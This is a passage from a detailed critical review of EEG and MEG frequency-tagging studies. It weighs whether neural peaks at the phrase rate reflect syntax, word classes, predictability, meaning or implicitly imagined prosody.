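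Forty people took part, and the researchers excluded 13 because of technical faults or poor scores on a memory task. The MEG spectra had equally large peaks at the two-word rate in both conditions. The researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which showed that the data were about 112 times more probable if there was no difference between the conditions than if there was a difference of roughly the size they had expected. This is much better evidence of no difference than a non-significant test would be.

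It is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 result for one-plus-three Mandarin sentences, where the two-word peak disappeared. Kalenkovich and colleagues cite a study by Tavano and colleagues that likewise found no difference between the two divisions.

How strongly this result counts against a phrase account depends on when the brain is supposed to respond. If it responds at the last word of each completed phrase, the phrase counts for *the cook* [*for Dina is making pancakes*] are 1, 0, 0, 2. The formula then gives a power of 1 at the two-word rate, against 9 for the two-plus-two sentence, and the experiment should have detected that difference. But a listener who has heard only *povar* can't yet know that the subject is over, since *Diny* might follow. If the response has to wait for the ending of *Dine*, it occurs at the second word in both sentences, and the predicted difference could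 vanish. The result is therefore strong evidence against a signal that marks phrase endings exactly where a linguist would draw them, but weaker evidence against one that depends on grouping in some other way.

The memory task may also have allowed shallow listening. Participants had to recognize sentences from the stream, and their median score was 69 out of 96, where guessing would give 48. They could presumably hear the crucial vowel, because eleven other people who heard the sentences one at a time correctly answered 87% of the questions that depended on it. It is less certain that the participants kept using the vowel through ten sentences without a pause. Kalenkovich and colleagues warn against taking the result as strong support for the word-vector model, which predicts much larger peaks at the harmonics of the sentence rate than they found.

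### The same word classes without the grammar

Other experimenters kept the word classes regular and removed the phrases. Burroughs, Kazanina and Houghton (2021), in *Grammatical category and the neural processing of phrases*, played streams of one-syllable English words to 20 people and recorded EEG. Words came at 3.125 Hz, and so pairs came at about 1.56 Hz. There were four kinds of stream:

- adjective and noun, as in *cold food, loud room*
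- adjective and verb, as in *rough give, ill tell*
- phrases of mixed types, as in *that word, send less*
- random words that form no phrases

The adjective-verb stream repeats its word classes as strictly as the adjective-noun stream but contains no phrases. The researchers chose its words so that a simulation with word vectors gave similar peaks for both streams. On a simple measure of how strongly the vectors alternated, where shuffled words score 1, the adjective-noun streams scored 1.87 and the adjective-verb streams 2.41. If word vectors drive the response, adjective-verb pairs such as *rough give* should produce at least as strong a response as adjective-noun pairs such as *cold food*.

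Phase coherence at the pair rate was above chance for adjective-noun phrases (*p* < 0.005) and higher than for adjective-verb pairs (*p* = 0.006), whose peak was not significant (*p* = 0.063). This is good evidence against the word-vector model as it stands, because the stream with more regular vectors produced the weaker response. But the non-significant adjective-verb peak is not good evidence that word class has no effect, because it became significant (*p* = 0.044) when the researchers restricted the analysis to the 16 of 20 participants who also heard the random words.

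The mixed phrases produced a small peak in people (*p* = 0.042, and *p* = 0.15 in the smaller group), but it could come from the words rather than from a response to phrases as such. No word class was meant to recur in these phrases, yet some regularity remained. In the six phrase types that Burroughs and colleagues list in their methods, verbs always come first and nouns always second, although an example stream does include *fish cry*. The mixed phrases scored 1.41 on the measure of alternation, and the word-vector simulation also produced a peak for them.

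The mixed phrases produced a weaker response than the adjective-noun phrases, which is a problem for the view that the peak reflects an abstract operation that joins any two words in the same way. The response may depend on which kinds of words combine, or the mixed streams may just be harder to follow. In a separate test, 32 of 33 people thought that an adjective-noun stream consisted of two-word phrases, and 24 of 27 thought so of a mixed stream. But 22 of 28 also thought so of random words, so these reports don't help much in choosing between the two explanations.

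Lo, Tung and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy, Not Lexical Regularity, Modulates Low-Frequency Neural Synchrony During Language Comprehension*, extended the test to whole sentences. They reversed the two halves of each Mandarin phrase, so that the equivalent of *cotton sheep eat grass* ("sheep eat grass") became *sheep cotton grass eat*. The formula above gives the same powers before and after such a swap, and the simulations likewise produced 1 Hz and 2 Hz peaks for the reversed phrases. This held for three kinds of word vector. (One kind came from the language model BERT, whose vectors depend on the surrounding words, so it isn't a pure test of an account based on single words.)

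The 31 listeners showed neither peak. Their 1 Hz response was stronger to real sentences than to any of the other streams (all *p* < 0.01), and their 2 Hz response was much stronger to sentences than to reversed phrases (*p* < 0.0001). Reversed phrases produced no stronger a response than a stream of words drawn at random from the same positions in other sentences.

The test is less decisive than it appears from these numbers, because reversing the syllables of some Mandarin items changes what the words are. In *Structural and sequential regularities modulate phrase-rate neural tracking*, Zhao, Martin and Coopmans (2024) compare this with turning *teach-er* into *er-teach*, which is no longer a noun. Other items contained two-part verbs, as in a sentence that runs roughly *red bird fly-fly*, and did not have a noun at every second position even before the reversal. For at least one kind of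 vector, the simulation of Lo and colleagues swapped the vectors of the original sentences. This assumes that a listener gets the same information from each syllable in its new place, which can't be right if the reversal broke up the word the syllable belonged to.

### Lists that should have beaten sentences

When two accounts predict peaks at the same frequency, the relative size of the peaks may still distinguish them. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Delta-band neural activity primarily tracks sentences instead of semantic properties of words*, used lists of two-syllable Mandarin nouns that alternated between living things and objects, such as *monkey* and *teacup*. Words came at 2 Hz, so the alternating pattern repeated at 1 Hz. They compared these lists with sentences of one noun and one verb, which also recurred at 1 Hz. The word vectors alternate more strongly in the lists, so the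 model predicts a larger 1 Hz peak for lists than for sentences.

The EEG of 32 listeners showed the reverse. They had to notice occasional abstract nouns such as *honor*, a task that requires attention to what each word means but not to sentences. Both streams produced a 1 Hz peak, and the peak for sentences was significantly larger (*p* = 0.001).

This contradicts the model, but a small change would rescue a word-based account. The model gives all 300 dimensions of a word vector equal weight, and there is no reason to expect the same of a scalp recording. If the recording is more sensitive to the difference between nouns and verbs than to the difference between animals and objects, a response to single words would also be larger for the sentences.

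There is a further alternative in how well one word predicts the next. Lu and colleagues calculated that the probability of word pairs varies at 1 Hz in the sentences but not in the lists. Each sentence also occurred between five and six times on average, so listeners could have learned which verb was coming. Word-pair probability can't explain why the lists produced a peak at all, but a brain that responded to both meaning and predictability could show a small peak for lists and a larger one for sentences. (The list peak grew when listeners had to group the words by a semantic rule.)

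### Crossing grammar with word class

Each of these experiments compares streams that differ in grammar or in the regularity of the words. Zhao, Martin and Coopmans varied both in the same listeners. They played one-syllable Mandarin words at 2 Hz, so that pairs of words came at 1 Hz, to 22 people and analysed the EEG of 20. Pilot participants with a detection task had tended to group the words even when the stream contained no phrases. To discourage such deliberate grouping, the researchers asked listeners only whether each stream was easy to understand.

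The table gives the *p*-value for a 1 Hz peak in each of the six kinds of stream.

| Stream | Phrases? | Word class repeats at 1 Hz? | Phase coherence | Evoked power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb + noun (*feed fish*) | Yes | Yes | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Verb + adverb (*put downwards*) | Yes | Yes | 0.002 | < 0.001 |
| Verb and adverb in either order | Yes | No | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Noun + random word (*electricity fake*) | No | Yes | 0.043 | 0.46 |
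| Random words | No | No | No peak | No peak |
| Verbs only | No | No | No peak | No peak |

The stream with verbs and adverbs in either order had a peak in phase coherence, which it should not have had if the brain tracked only word classes. The nouns with random words also had one, which they should not have had if the brain tracked only phrases. Each peak only just passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the one for nouns with random words did not appear in evoked power.

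An analysis of variance on four of the streams found an effect of grammatical structure (*p* = 0.002) and an effect of word-class repetition (*p* = 0.017), with no sign that either depended on the other (*p* = 0.57). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the brain tracks both kinds of regularity. This is the most informative design of the group, and the conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for a separate effect of word class is thinner than the analysis suggests. It comes from two comparisons:

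- Verb-adverb phrases in a fixed order produced a stronger response than the same kind of phrase in either order (*p* = 0.012). But the fixed order also keeps the head, the word that determines what kind of phrase it is, in the same place. The researchers themselves use this comparison as evidence that the brain is sensitive to the position of the head, which is a property of phrases.
- Nouns with random words did not produce a significantly stronger response than random words alone (*p* = 0.14). This is the comparison that isolates word class from grammar.

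The verb-adverb stream also differs from the noun stream in more than grammar, because it repeats two word classes and the noun stream repeats only one. Comparing a stream of verbs and adverbs in either order with a stream of random words avoids this problem, since neither repeats a word class at 1 Hz. The grammatical stream still produced a stronger response in that comparison (*p* = 0.017).

Verb-noun phrases also produced a stronger response than verb-adverb phrases (*p* = 0.034). Zhao and colleagues suggest that a verb like *feed* needs a noun to complete its meaning, whereas an adverb is optional. They can't exclude the simpler possibility of another word-class effect, in which the brain responds differently to nouns and adverbs.

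### Probability as a cue to units

Words in grammatical phrases are also easier to predict from one another than words in scrambled phrases. For example, *food* is more likely to follow *cold* than *give* is to follow *rough*. A brain that reacted to each unlikely word would produce the surprise pattern in the table of responses, and that pattern has the same two peaks as the phrase count.

People can pick up such a rhythm without knowing the language. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues played streams of two-syllable Chinese words to native Dutch speakers who knew no Chinese. The listeners' only cue to the words was that syllables predicted each other within a word but not across a word boundary. Tracking at the word rate emerged during the experiment. The English speakers who heard Mandarin in the 2016 study showed no comparable peak, perhaps because they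 heard too little of it or because its probabilities were less regular.

The Dutch listeners may have learned the two-syllable units and responded to each one as a whole, or they may have responded only to the syllables that were hard to predict. Either response would produce the same peak without grammar, so a regular pattern of probabilities appears to be enough for a peak. Such a pattern isn't necessary for a peak at the sentence rate, because the English sentences of 2016 produced one with constant probabilities, but that control didn't settle whether it is necessary at the phrase rate.

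This leaves a gap in the experiments that compare grammatical with ungrammatical pairs. Zhao and colleagues tested whether transitional probability predicted the size of the response and found no relation (*p* = 0.92). But they used one average probability for each of the three grammatical streams, so the analysis had only three values. They left out the nouns paired with random words because such pairs were too rare in their text collection to give a reliable average. The analysis therefore shows that probability doesn't explain the differences among grammatical streams, but probability could still contribute to the difference between phrases and non-phrases, which Burroughs and Lo also relied on.

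### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the conflict comes from using a threshold to call an effect present or absent. Burroughs and colleagues found an adjective-verb peak with a *p*-value of 0.063 in 20 people and 0.044 in 16 of them. Zhao and colleagues found a peak for nouns with random words in one measure but not the other. A weak response to word class would produce mixed results like these. In direct comparisons, grammatical streams with regular word classes produce a larger response than ungrammatical ones. I would put more weight on this difference than on whether each small peak passes 0.05.

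The Russian result seems to conflict with the other two because the manipulation was different. Burroughs and Lo replaced grammatical streams with ungrammatical ones, while Kalenkovich and colleagues compared two grammatical streams that divide in different places. A response that requires words to combine, but need not follow exactly where the sentence divides, would fit all three results. Lo and colleagues add that the Russian prediction depends on a particular analysis of the verb phrase. In some theories of syntax, *is making pancakes* is a phrase inside *is making pancakes for Dina*, so the last word of the sentence completes three phrases instead of two. With counts of 1, 0, 0, 3, the predicted power at the two-word rate rises from 1 to 4, which is closer to the 9 for *Dina's cook*.

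Removing the grammar also makes word classes harder to recognize, because listeners often need context to know what class a word belongs to. *Fear* is a noun in *sensed fear*, but on its own it could be a verb. The problem is worse in spoken Mandarin, where many words share a syllable and listeners often need a neighbouring word to tell which one the speaker means. When experimenters scramble a phrase, its word classes may still follow a regular pattern, but listeners can no longer recognize them reliably. A missing peak could then mean either that the brain does not track word classes or that it had no regular word classes to track. Burroughs and colleagues reduced this problem by avoiding words that could be either a noun or a verb, which is one reason to trust their comparison more than the reversed phrases.

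Listeners may also pay less attention to nonsense. The response at the word rate offers a partial check, because it should weaken if people stop listening. It did not differ reliably between streams in the experiments of Lo and of Zhao, and Burroughs and colleagues found no sign that it was weaker for *rough give* than for *cold food*. But the sound also has a rhythm at the word rate, so the response could stay strong in listeners who hear each word but make little effort to understand it.

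The third premise is false for the 2016 sentences, because their word classes recur at the phrase and sentence rates. Frank and Yang's model is not an adequate replacement, because it predicts that listeners will respond strongly to *rough give* and to reversed phrases, and they don't. Something about phrases whose words go together adds to the response, and probability is unlikely to explain all of it. The rest need not be syntax, because every stream that lost its grammar in these experiments also lost most of its meaning. For example, unlike *cold food*, *rough give* doesn't describe a thing or an action.

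## Meaning as a cue to how words group

*Rough give* is ungrammatical and also makes no sense, so the weak response to it does not show whether listeners need grammar or meaning. They might group *dry* with *fur* because fur can be dry, and *rubs* with *skin* because people rub skin. They would only have to know what the words mean and try each one with its neighbour. These pairs would recur at the phrase rate, just as the noun phrase and the verb phrase do.

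This differs from the word-class account because Frank and Yang's model never joins *dry* to *fur*, whereas a listener who groups by meaning does. If listeners group by meaning, the fourth premise, that they group the words, would be true, but the fifth, that the grouping follows syntax, would be false or at least exaggerated.

Meaning alone can't determine how the words group, though. *Fur rubs* also makes sense, and *dry skin* makes more sense than *dry fur*, yet nobody takes the sentence to be about dry skin. Listeners must at least use the order of the words. They might need only a crude habit, such as pairing words from the start of the sentence whenever a pair makes sense. That would work for a long stream of sentences with the same structure, but not for much ordinary speech.

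### Replacing, helping or following syntax

Meaning could affect the response in at least three ways:

- **Meaning replaces syntax.** Listeners join neighbouring words that fit together and do little or no grammatical analysis. Grammatical nonsense should then produce a weak response or none, and related words should produce one even in an ungrammatical order.
- **Meaning helps syntax.** Listeners group by grammar, but knowing the words makes this easier. Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Structure and Meaning on Cortical Tracking of Linguistic Units*, give the example of *saw the book on the table* and *put the book on the table*. The word classes are the same, but *put* requires a place and *saw* does not. Nonsense should still produce a response, which should weaken if the words give less help.
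- **Meaning follows syntax.** Listeners group by grammar and then work out what each group means, and this later work adds to the recorded signal. Nonsense should produce a weaker response even when the grouping itself goes smoothly.

A weaker but still present response to nonsense fits both the hypothesis that meaning helps to group the words and the hypothesis that the response follows the meaning itself. To separate them, experimenters need sentences whose words give the usual help with grouping but whose combined meaning is odd.

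### The trouble with jabberwocky

The obvious way to remove meaning and keep syntax is to use jabberwocky, which has real grammatical words and endings but invented content words. Coopmans and colleagues used Dutch examples such as *de jormen gaat zijn lumse met haar luisberk malpen*, roughly "the jormen will malp his lumse with her luisberk".

Their experiment followed up an earlier one in which 29 Dutch speakers heard three kinds of natural speech. There were ordinary sentences, such as one about timid heroes who pluck flowers, jabberwocky versions with the same structure and a sentence-like melody, and scrambled lists of the same real words. Because phrases in natural speech have no fixed rate, the experimenters filtered the speech envelope and the EEG to the range of frequencies at which phrases occurred, and then calculated the mutual information between the two:

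MI(EEG; speech) = *H*(EEG) + *H*(speech) − *H*(EEG, speech)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the speech and the EEG are unrelated, the uncertainty about both together equals the sum of their separate uncertainties, so the mutual information is zero. It rises as the speech becomes more informative about the EEG.

In the phrase range, sentences had higher mutual information than either jabberwocky or word lists (both *p* < 0.001). These differences disappeared when the experimenters played the recordings backwards, which preserves much of their rhythm. The difference between sentences and jabberwocky weakens the idea that the response depends on syntax alone, since jabberwocky has syntax too. All three hypotheses about meaning predict a weaker response to jabberwocky, so the result doesn't help us choose among them.

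The loss of meaning may not even have been responsible. A listener who has never heard the verb *malp* doesn't know whether it requires an object, so jabberwocky also removes some grammatical information. Listeners also can't recognize the invented words or predict them well, and they may stop trying to understand.

Jabberwocky would be an equally poor control if the response had stayed strong, because it keeps several cues besides syntax:

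- The function words *de*, *zijn* and *haar* ("the", "his" and "her") each come at the start of a noun phrase, so a brain that reacted only to these words would often respond once per phrase.
- Endings such as the *-en* of *malpen* help to identify the class of an invented word.
- When a person reads the sentence aloud naturally, the melody and timing can mark the phrases.

Some meaning also survives. A Dutch listener can still tell that somebody is going to do something involving something of his and something of hers.

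The computer model in *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure* produced much the same rhythms for jabberwocky as for real sentences. No comparable human recordings existed in 2017. The weaker human response to jabberwocky suggests that people rely on information about individual words that the model does not need, but the response could also be weaker because people had trouble recognizing the words or stopped paying attention.

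### Sentences that are grammatical and absurd

Coopmans and colleagues therefore added two kinds of sentence made entirely of real words. One is syntactic prose, which is grammatical but makes no sense, such as the Dutch for *an achievement will lead the concept to the sleeves*. The other contains idioms such as *een vinger aan de pols houden*, literally "to keep a finger on the wrist", which means to check that everything is going well. The idiom has ordinary grammar, but readers can't work out its usual meaning from the words alone.

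The researchers recorded EEG from 38 people and measured tracking in two ways. Speech tracking is the mutual information between the EEG and the speech envelope, as before. For syntax tracking, they replaced the envelope with a signal that is 1 during the last word of each phrase and 0 otherwise, so it carries no information about loudness or melody. The table shows the difference from ordinary sentences on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, −0.74 means a little under half as much mutual information.

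| Compared with ordinary sentences | Speech tracking | Syntax tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Idioms | −0.05 (*p* = 0.61) | −0.19 (*p* = 0.14) |
| Syntactic prose | −0.30 (*p* = 0.007) | −0.12 (*p* = 0.23) |
| Jabberwocky | −0.38 (*p* = 0.002) | −0.74 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Word lists | See below | −0.35 (*p* = 0.005) |

Syntax tracking hardly changed between ordinary sentences, idioms and nonsensical syntactic prose, but the brain did distinguish them by meaning. The N400, a negative voltage that peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word begins, is larger when the word is unexpected or fits badly. At the final verb, it was larger for syntactic prose than for ordinary sentences, and smaller for idioms.

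Coopmans and colleagues conclude that tracking depends on what the words contribute to building a structure, not on whether the finished structure makes sense. This counts against the idea that meaning replaces syntax. It also counts against the idea that some of the signal comes from working out a sensible combined meaning, because idioms and syntactic prose should then lack that part of the signal. The idea that meaning helps syntax fits the results better, although the help may come from facts such as *put* requiring a place, which many linguists would count as part of a word's syntax.

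The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Speech tracking was reliably weaker for syntactic prose, but syntax tracking was not. Coopmans and colleagues suspect small acoustic differences between the recordings, which could affect speech tracking directly. They may be right, but a *p*-value of 0.23 doesn't establish that syntax tracking was equal across conditions. Idioms are also a weak test of the following hypothesis, since listeners usually start interpreting them literally before recognizing them.

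Another weakness is that the phrases in syntactic prose, such as *an achievement*, *the concept* or *the sleeves*, often make sense by themselves and become odd only when the sentence combines them. A listener who grouped words purely by how well their meanings fit could handle these noun phrases easily. Coopmans and colleagues themselves point out that much of the combining at the phrase level joined a determiner to a noun, which involves little meaning. A better test of whether meaning replaces syntax would use phrases that are absurd by themselves, such as *dry concept*.

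The last two rows of the table raise a different problem. Scrambled lists have no phrases, so the researchers marked the words that stood where phrases would have ended in the original sentence. Tracking of these arbitrary marks dropped by less than tracking of the real phrase endings in jabberwocky. The measure must therefore respond to something besides phrases, and the presence of real words is a likely candidate. If so, some of the large drop for jabberwocky reflects the missing words and not weaker grouping. (In speech tracking, sentences also beat word lists, but the researchers could not show that the advantage was any smaller when they played both backwards, so it may come from the sound.)

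Predictability doesn't explain the pattern well. Syntactic prose and jabberwocky have similarly low transitional probabilities, yet syntax tracking was much stronger for syntactic prose (*p* < 0.001). Idioms, which are fixed expressions with high transitional probabilities, were tracked no better than ordinary sentences.

### Absurd phrases in Turkish

An experiment in Turkish includes the missing absurd phrases. In *Neural Tracking of Language Emerges from Distributed Synchronization, Sensitivity to Syntax*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Tezcan, Coopmans and Martin (2026) recorded MEG responses to evenly timed words. A typical sentence is *aç kadın kurabiyeleri yedi*, literally "hungry woman cookies ate". Words came at 2.5 Hz, phrases at 1.25 Hz and sentences at 0.625 Hz.

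Two of the six kinds of stream test whether meaning replaces syntax. In one, both the noun phrase and the verb phrase were grammatical but absurd. In the other, the researchers put four related words in an ungrammatical order, though the right order would have made a sensible sentence. The words in the two streams were about equally hard to predict. If listeners group by meaning, the related words should produce the stronger response.

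At the phrase rate, the absurd sentences had more power than the disordered ones and did not differ reliably from sensible sentences. This is better evidence against replacement than the Dutch result, because here the nonsense is inside the phrases. It also agrees with the missing peaks that Lo and colleagues found for *sheep cotton grass eat*, where related words are still next to each other, although reversing the order broke up some of the words.

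Another stream contained groups of four related words in no fixed order. The words in each group could have formed a sentence, so a brain that only registered a change of topic every four words might have shown a rhythm at the sentence rate. The stream produced no significant peak at that rate.

Turkish word order also reduces the word-class problem. If adjectives, nouns and verbs evoke responses of *a*, *n* and *v*, then the earlier formula gives a phrase-rate power of

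(*a* − *n* + *n* − *v*)² = (*a* − *v*)²

A simple response to nouns can't produce the phrase-rate peak here, as it can in English, because the responses to the nouns cancel at that rate. Tezcan and colleagues say that this order avoids any repetition of word classes at the phrase rate, but a difference between the responses to adjectives and verbs would still produce power there, as a harmonic of the sentence rate. Lists of unrelated words with a fixed, ungrammatical order of word classes did produce peaks at both the phrase and sentence rates. A peak for absurd sentences is therefore weak evidence of grouping by itself. The larger peak for absurd sentences than for disordered ones is more informative, because word classes repeat every four words in both.

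Phase coherence at the sentence rate was higher for sensible sentences than for every other stream, including the absurd sentences. People may find it easier to assemble a whole sentence when its parts fit together in meaning, or they may do some extra processing once they understand it. The sensible sentences were also the most predictable, so predictability could explain the difference instead.

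In *Neural dynamics differentially encode phrases and sentences during spoken language comprehension*, Bai, Meyer and Martin (2022) instead changed the structure while keeping the meaning nearly constant. They compared Dutch phrases such as *de rode vaas* ("the red vase") with sentences such as *de vaas is rood* ("the vase is red"). Each had four syllables and lasted one second, and they matched the sound so closely that their acoustic tests showed no difference between the two kinds. Sentences produced more power and more phase synchronization in the EEG than phrases did.

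Both expressions connect redness with a vase, so the result is a problem for any account in which the signal depends only on which concepts go together. But their meanings don't match exactly. *The vase is red* is a claim that could be false, while *the red vase* only picks out an object. The words differ too, since the sentence needs *is* and, in Dutch, the phrase needs an *-e* on the adjective. Bai and colleagues accept that such differences probably can't be fully separated from syntax in languages like Dutch and English.

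### Grouping a monkey with a teacup

These results make it unlikely that meaning simply replaces syntax when people listen to sentences. But people's brains can respond at the rate of word groups even when there is no sentence. Jin, Lu and Ding (2020), in *Low-frequency neural activity reflects rule-based chunking during speech listening*, played Mandarin nouns at 2 Hz to 16 people and taught them to divide the stream into pairs, which came at 1 Hz. In one condition, the nouns in a pair had to name either two living things or two nonliving things. In the other, each pair had to contain one of each. The listeners had to detect sequences that contained an invalid pair, and they judged about 85% of sequences correctly in both conditions.

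The experiment partly tested a different explanation, based on meaning, in which listeners don't group the words at all. The brain's response to a word is usually smaller when the previous word is related to it. A stream in which related and unrelated neighbours alternate could therefore produce a 1 Hz rhythm in the brain's response even if listeners don't group the words into pairs.

Jin and colleagues separated this from grouping by using sequences that were the same in both conditions except for their starting point. With *N* for nonliving and *L* for living, and with brackets around the pairs that listeners had to form, they ran as follows:

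- Same category: [*N N*] [*L L*] [*N N*] [*L L*] …
- Different category: [*N L*] [*L N*] [*N L*] [*L N*] …

Removing the first word of the lower sequence gives *L L N N*, in which related neighbours come one word earlier than the brackets would suggest. If the brain only reacts to how related each word is to the last, its 1 Hz response should shift by one word, or half a second, between conditions. The resulting phase difference is

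360° × 1 Hz × 0.5 s = 180°

If the response follows the pairs, the difference should be 0°, because a new pair starts at the same moments in both conditions.

The average difference was 0.5°, with a 99% confidence interval from −22.9° to 18.7°. When the pairs came in random order, it was 20.3°, still much closer to 0° than to 180°. There was also no significant peak at 0.5 Hz, the rate at which the pattern of living and nonliving things repeats in the regular sequences. A response to each word's category alone would have produced a peak at that rate.

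This is stronger evidence of grouping than a spectral peak alone, because the researchers could compare each person's phase under two different rules.

The result weakens both the relatedness explanation and a simple version of the replacement hypothesis in which words group because they resemble each other. Listeners could group *monkey* with *teacup* about as well as *monkey* with *panda*. To follow the rule, they still had to know that a monkey is alive and a teacup isn't. But they used meaning only to judge whether a pair was valid, and the instructions determined the pairs.

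Jin and colleagues' experiment provides less evidence about how people group words without being given a rule. The categories were broad, so words within them may have been too weakly related to produce much of a relatedness effect. Listeners also had to make a decision about every pair, and could predict the category of its second word from the first. The researchers acknowledge that the 1 Hz response could come from attention or prediction that begins after the listener has identified the pairs.

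In the 2016 artificial-grammar experiment, listeners showed a sentence-rate peak for meaningless syllables once they had learned which slot each syllable belonged in, so meaning is not necessary for a peak. The noun pairs follow no grammatical rule of Mandarin, so natural-language syntax isn't necessary either.

Time may also constrain grouping. *How Low-Frequency Neural Activity Structures Language in Time* (Henke, Maess and Meyer, 2026) discusses a window of two to three seconds that may limit how many words people can integrate at once. The four-word sentences in the frequency-tagged streams are all shorter than that, so this limit would not force listeners to divide them into phrases.

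People can group words without meaning, or without natural syntax, but that doesn't establish what they use when both are available. The Turkish comparison is more relevant to that question because its listeners heard their own language and had no grouping rule to apply. It suggests that, at the phrase rate, grammatical order matters more than how well the meanings fit together. But a grammatical phrase is also easier to imagine spoken with a natural rhythm, even if it is absurd.

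## Prosody that listeners supply themselves

Someone silently reading *dry fur rubs skin* may still imagine a slight break after *fur*. This is implicit prosody, the grouping that a reader or listener supplies mentally when the stimulus carries none. The Turkish listeners could have supplied it too, and more easily for an absurd sentence in the right order than for related words in the wrong order. If the brain responds to imagined breaks, it could produce a peak at the phrase rate even though the audio contains no prosody. The fifth premise would then fail because the peak would reflect prosodic groups, which do not always match syntactic ones.

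### Breaks that nobody pronounced

Long before 2016, EEG researchers had found evidence of implicit prosody that was separate from the peaks. The closure positive shift is a slow positive voltage at the end of a prosodic phrase, and it can last 400 to 500 milliseconds. In *Overt and implicit prosody contribute to neurophysiological responses previously attributed to grammatical processing*, Anastasia Glushko, David Poeppel and Karsten Steinhauer review where it occurs. Listeners show it when a speaker marks a boundary. Silent readers show it at commas, after long phrases, and at places where an experimenter has told them to imagine a break. Listeners also show it when speech lacks the usual boundary cues.

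Imagined prosody can affect how people understand a sentence. In *While Anastasia was eating lunch was served to other students*, readers tend to take *lunch* as what Anastasia was eating and then have to start again at *was served*. A comma after *eating* can prevent the mistake. Glushko's doctoral thesis, *Concurrent rhythms of prosody and syntax in the neurophysiological tracking of sentence structure* (2020), describes an experiment in which Steinhauer and Friederici had people listen to a melody and then silently read sentences with this kind of ambiguity. When the melody suggested the wrong grouping, the readers' EEG showed the response that usually accompanies such a restart.

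A voltage shift that lasted nearly half a second and recurred with every phrase would add power at the phrase rate. Prosody could therefore explain the peaks, but this doesn't show that people listening to a rapid, monotonous stream imagine the breaks.

### *John likes big trees*

To separate syntax from implicit prosody, experimenters need sentences that the two divide in different places. Glushko and colleagues give the example *John likes big trees*. Its syntactic grouping is

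[John] [likes [big trees]]

since *does* can replace *likes big trees* but no single word can replace *John likes*. But a speaker can comfortably say *John likes | big trees*, with two words on each side of the break, and speakers often prefer prosodic phrases of similar length.

The 2016 sentences could not separate syntactic grouping from prosodic grouping. In *dry fur rubs skin*, the main syntactic boundary is also the natural place for a break. In the one-plus-three sentence about braising soup dumplings, a break in the middle would fall inside the word *guàntāngbāo*, and listeners would avoid it because they know the word, without needing syntax. Syntax and implicit prosody therefore both predict a 2 Hz peak for the two-plus-two sentences and none for the one-plus-three sentences. Both also predict a 1 Hz peak, since a whole sentence normally makes one large prosodic unit.

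The other controls don't rule out imagined prosody either. Shuffled syllables contain no phrases that a listener could imagine a melody for, and listeners who know no Chinese can't tell where the words end. Each trial also repeated one sentence structure, so listeners could have settled on a silent melody in the first few sentences and reused it for the rest.

### Twenty-six German speakers

Glushko and colleagues built the missing comparison in German. They synthesized one-syllable words separately, gave each a length of 320 milliseconds, flattened the pitch and equalized the loudness. Four words made a sentence:

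- *Der Tisch steht da*, "the table stands there", divides into two words and two.
- *Lars mag das Bild*, "Lars likes the picture", divides into one and three, but leaves room for a break after *mag*.

Words came at 3.125 Hz and sentences at 0.78 Hz. 1.56 Hz is best called the half-sentence rate, because the main phrases recur at that rate only in the two-plus-two sentences. The 26 listeners heard twelve sentences at a time and reported whether any was absurd, such as the German for *the tent laughs lamely*.

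Sentences like *Lars mag das Bild* produced a clear half-sentence peak (*p* < 0.001), though they should have produced none if the brain followed only the main syntactic division. The peak was also larger than the one for the two-plus-two sentences (*p* < 0.001), which nobody had predicted. The researchers conclude that listeners silently placed a break in the middle.

Poeppel also co-wrote the 2016 study, and Glushko thanks Nai Ding for sharing part of his analysis code. The challenge therefore came partly from the original group and used closely related methods, so a difference in technique is unlikely to explain the new result.

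The researchers also report that the peak appeared again in a larger group of 36 people who took part only in the first run without prosody. This was probably not an independent replication, because the 36 seem to include most or all of the original 26 participants. The paper reports that 11 other people began the study without completing it, which makes 37 in total. The thesis also mentions 37 people, one of whom was excluded for poor understanding of the sentences. The larger sample makes the estimate more reliable, but it doesn't show that the result would recur in new listeners.

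Glushko and colleagues give two further reasons to think that the half-sentence peaks have different causes in the two kinds of sentence. One is that people with a large peak for one kind did not tend to have a large peak for the other (*r* = 0.03, *p* = 0.87), whereas their sentence-rate peaks were correlated (*r* = 0.48, *p* = 0.013). (The paper labels these values *r*², but they match its *p*-values only as *r*.) With only 26 people, though, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from roughly −0.36 to 0.41, so the half-sentence peaks could still be moderately related.

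The other reason is that the peak was strongest towards the back of the head for two-plus-two sentences and more evenly spread for one-plus-three sentences. This suggests that the brain activity differs, but the sentences also contain different words in different orders, so it doesn't show that prosody is the cause.

### Other sources of the half-sentence peak

The conclusion that listeners imagined a break is reached by elimination. The reasoning is that listeners must have supplied the rhythm behind the peak, because neither a main phrase boundary nor a sound recurs at its rate. At least three other explanations remain.

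One possibility is that the peak is a harmonic of the response to whole sentences, since 1.56 Hz is twice 0.78 Hz. To test this, Glushko played meaningless syllables to 11 German speakers and grouped them by pitch, with either one low syllable followed by three high ones or two low followed by two high. The one-plus-three groups produced a peak at the rate of the whole sequence but no significant peak at twice that rate. The two-plus-two groups produced peaks at both rates. The one-plus-three Mandarin sentences in the 2016 study also produced a peak at the sentence rate but no significant peak at twice that rate.

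This shows that a response to a four-syllable unit can lack a visible second harmonic, but the response to *Lars mag das Bild* may still have one. Harmonics depend on the shape of the response, and the response to a low note followed by three high ones may have a different shape from the response to a sentence. A non-significant result in 11 people is also weak evidence that a peak is absent. The spectrum for the German sentences has a peak at three times the sentence rate, which Glushko and colleagues describe as a harmonic. A repeating wave can have a third harmonic without a second only if its shape is suitably symmetrical, and there is no particular reason to expect that here. The different scalp patterns are better evidence against a harmonic, because a harmonic from a single source should have the same pattern as the sentence response.

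Word class is another possible source. Most of the German sentences of both kinds contain exactly one determiner or preposition, in first position in *der Tisch steht da* and in third position in *Lars mag das Bild*. Suppose that the brain responds a little less to these short, common words than to all others. Using the earlier formula, with 0 for such a word and 1 for any other, the half-sentence power is

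- two plus two: (0 − 1 + 1 − 1)² = 1
- one plus three: (1 − 1 + 0 − 1)² = 1

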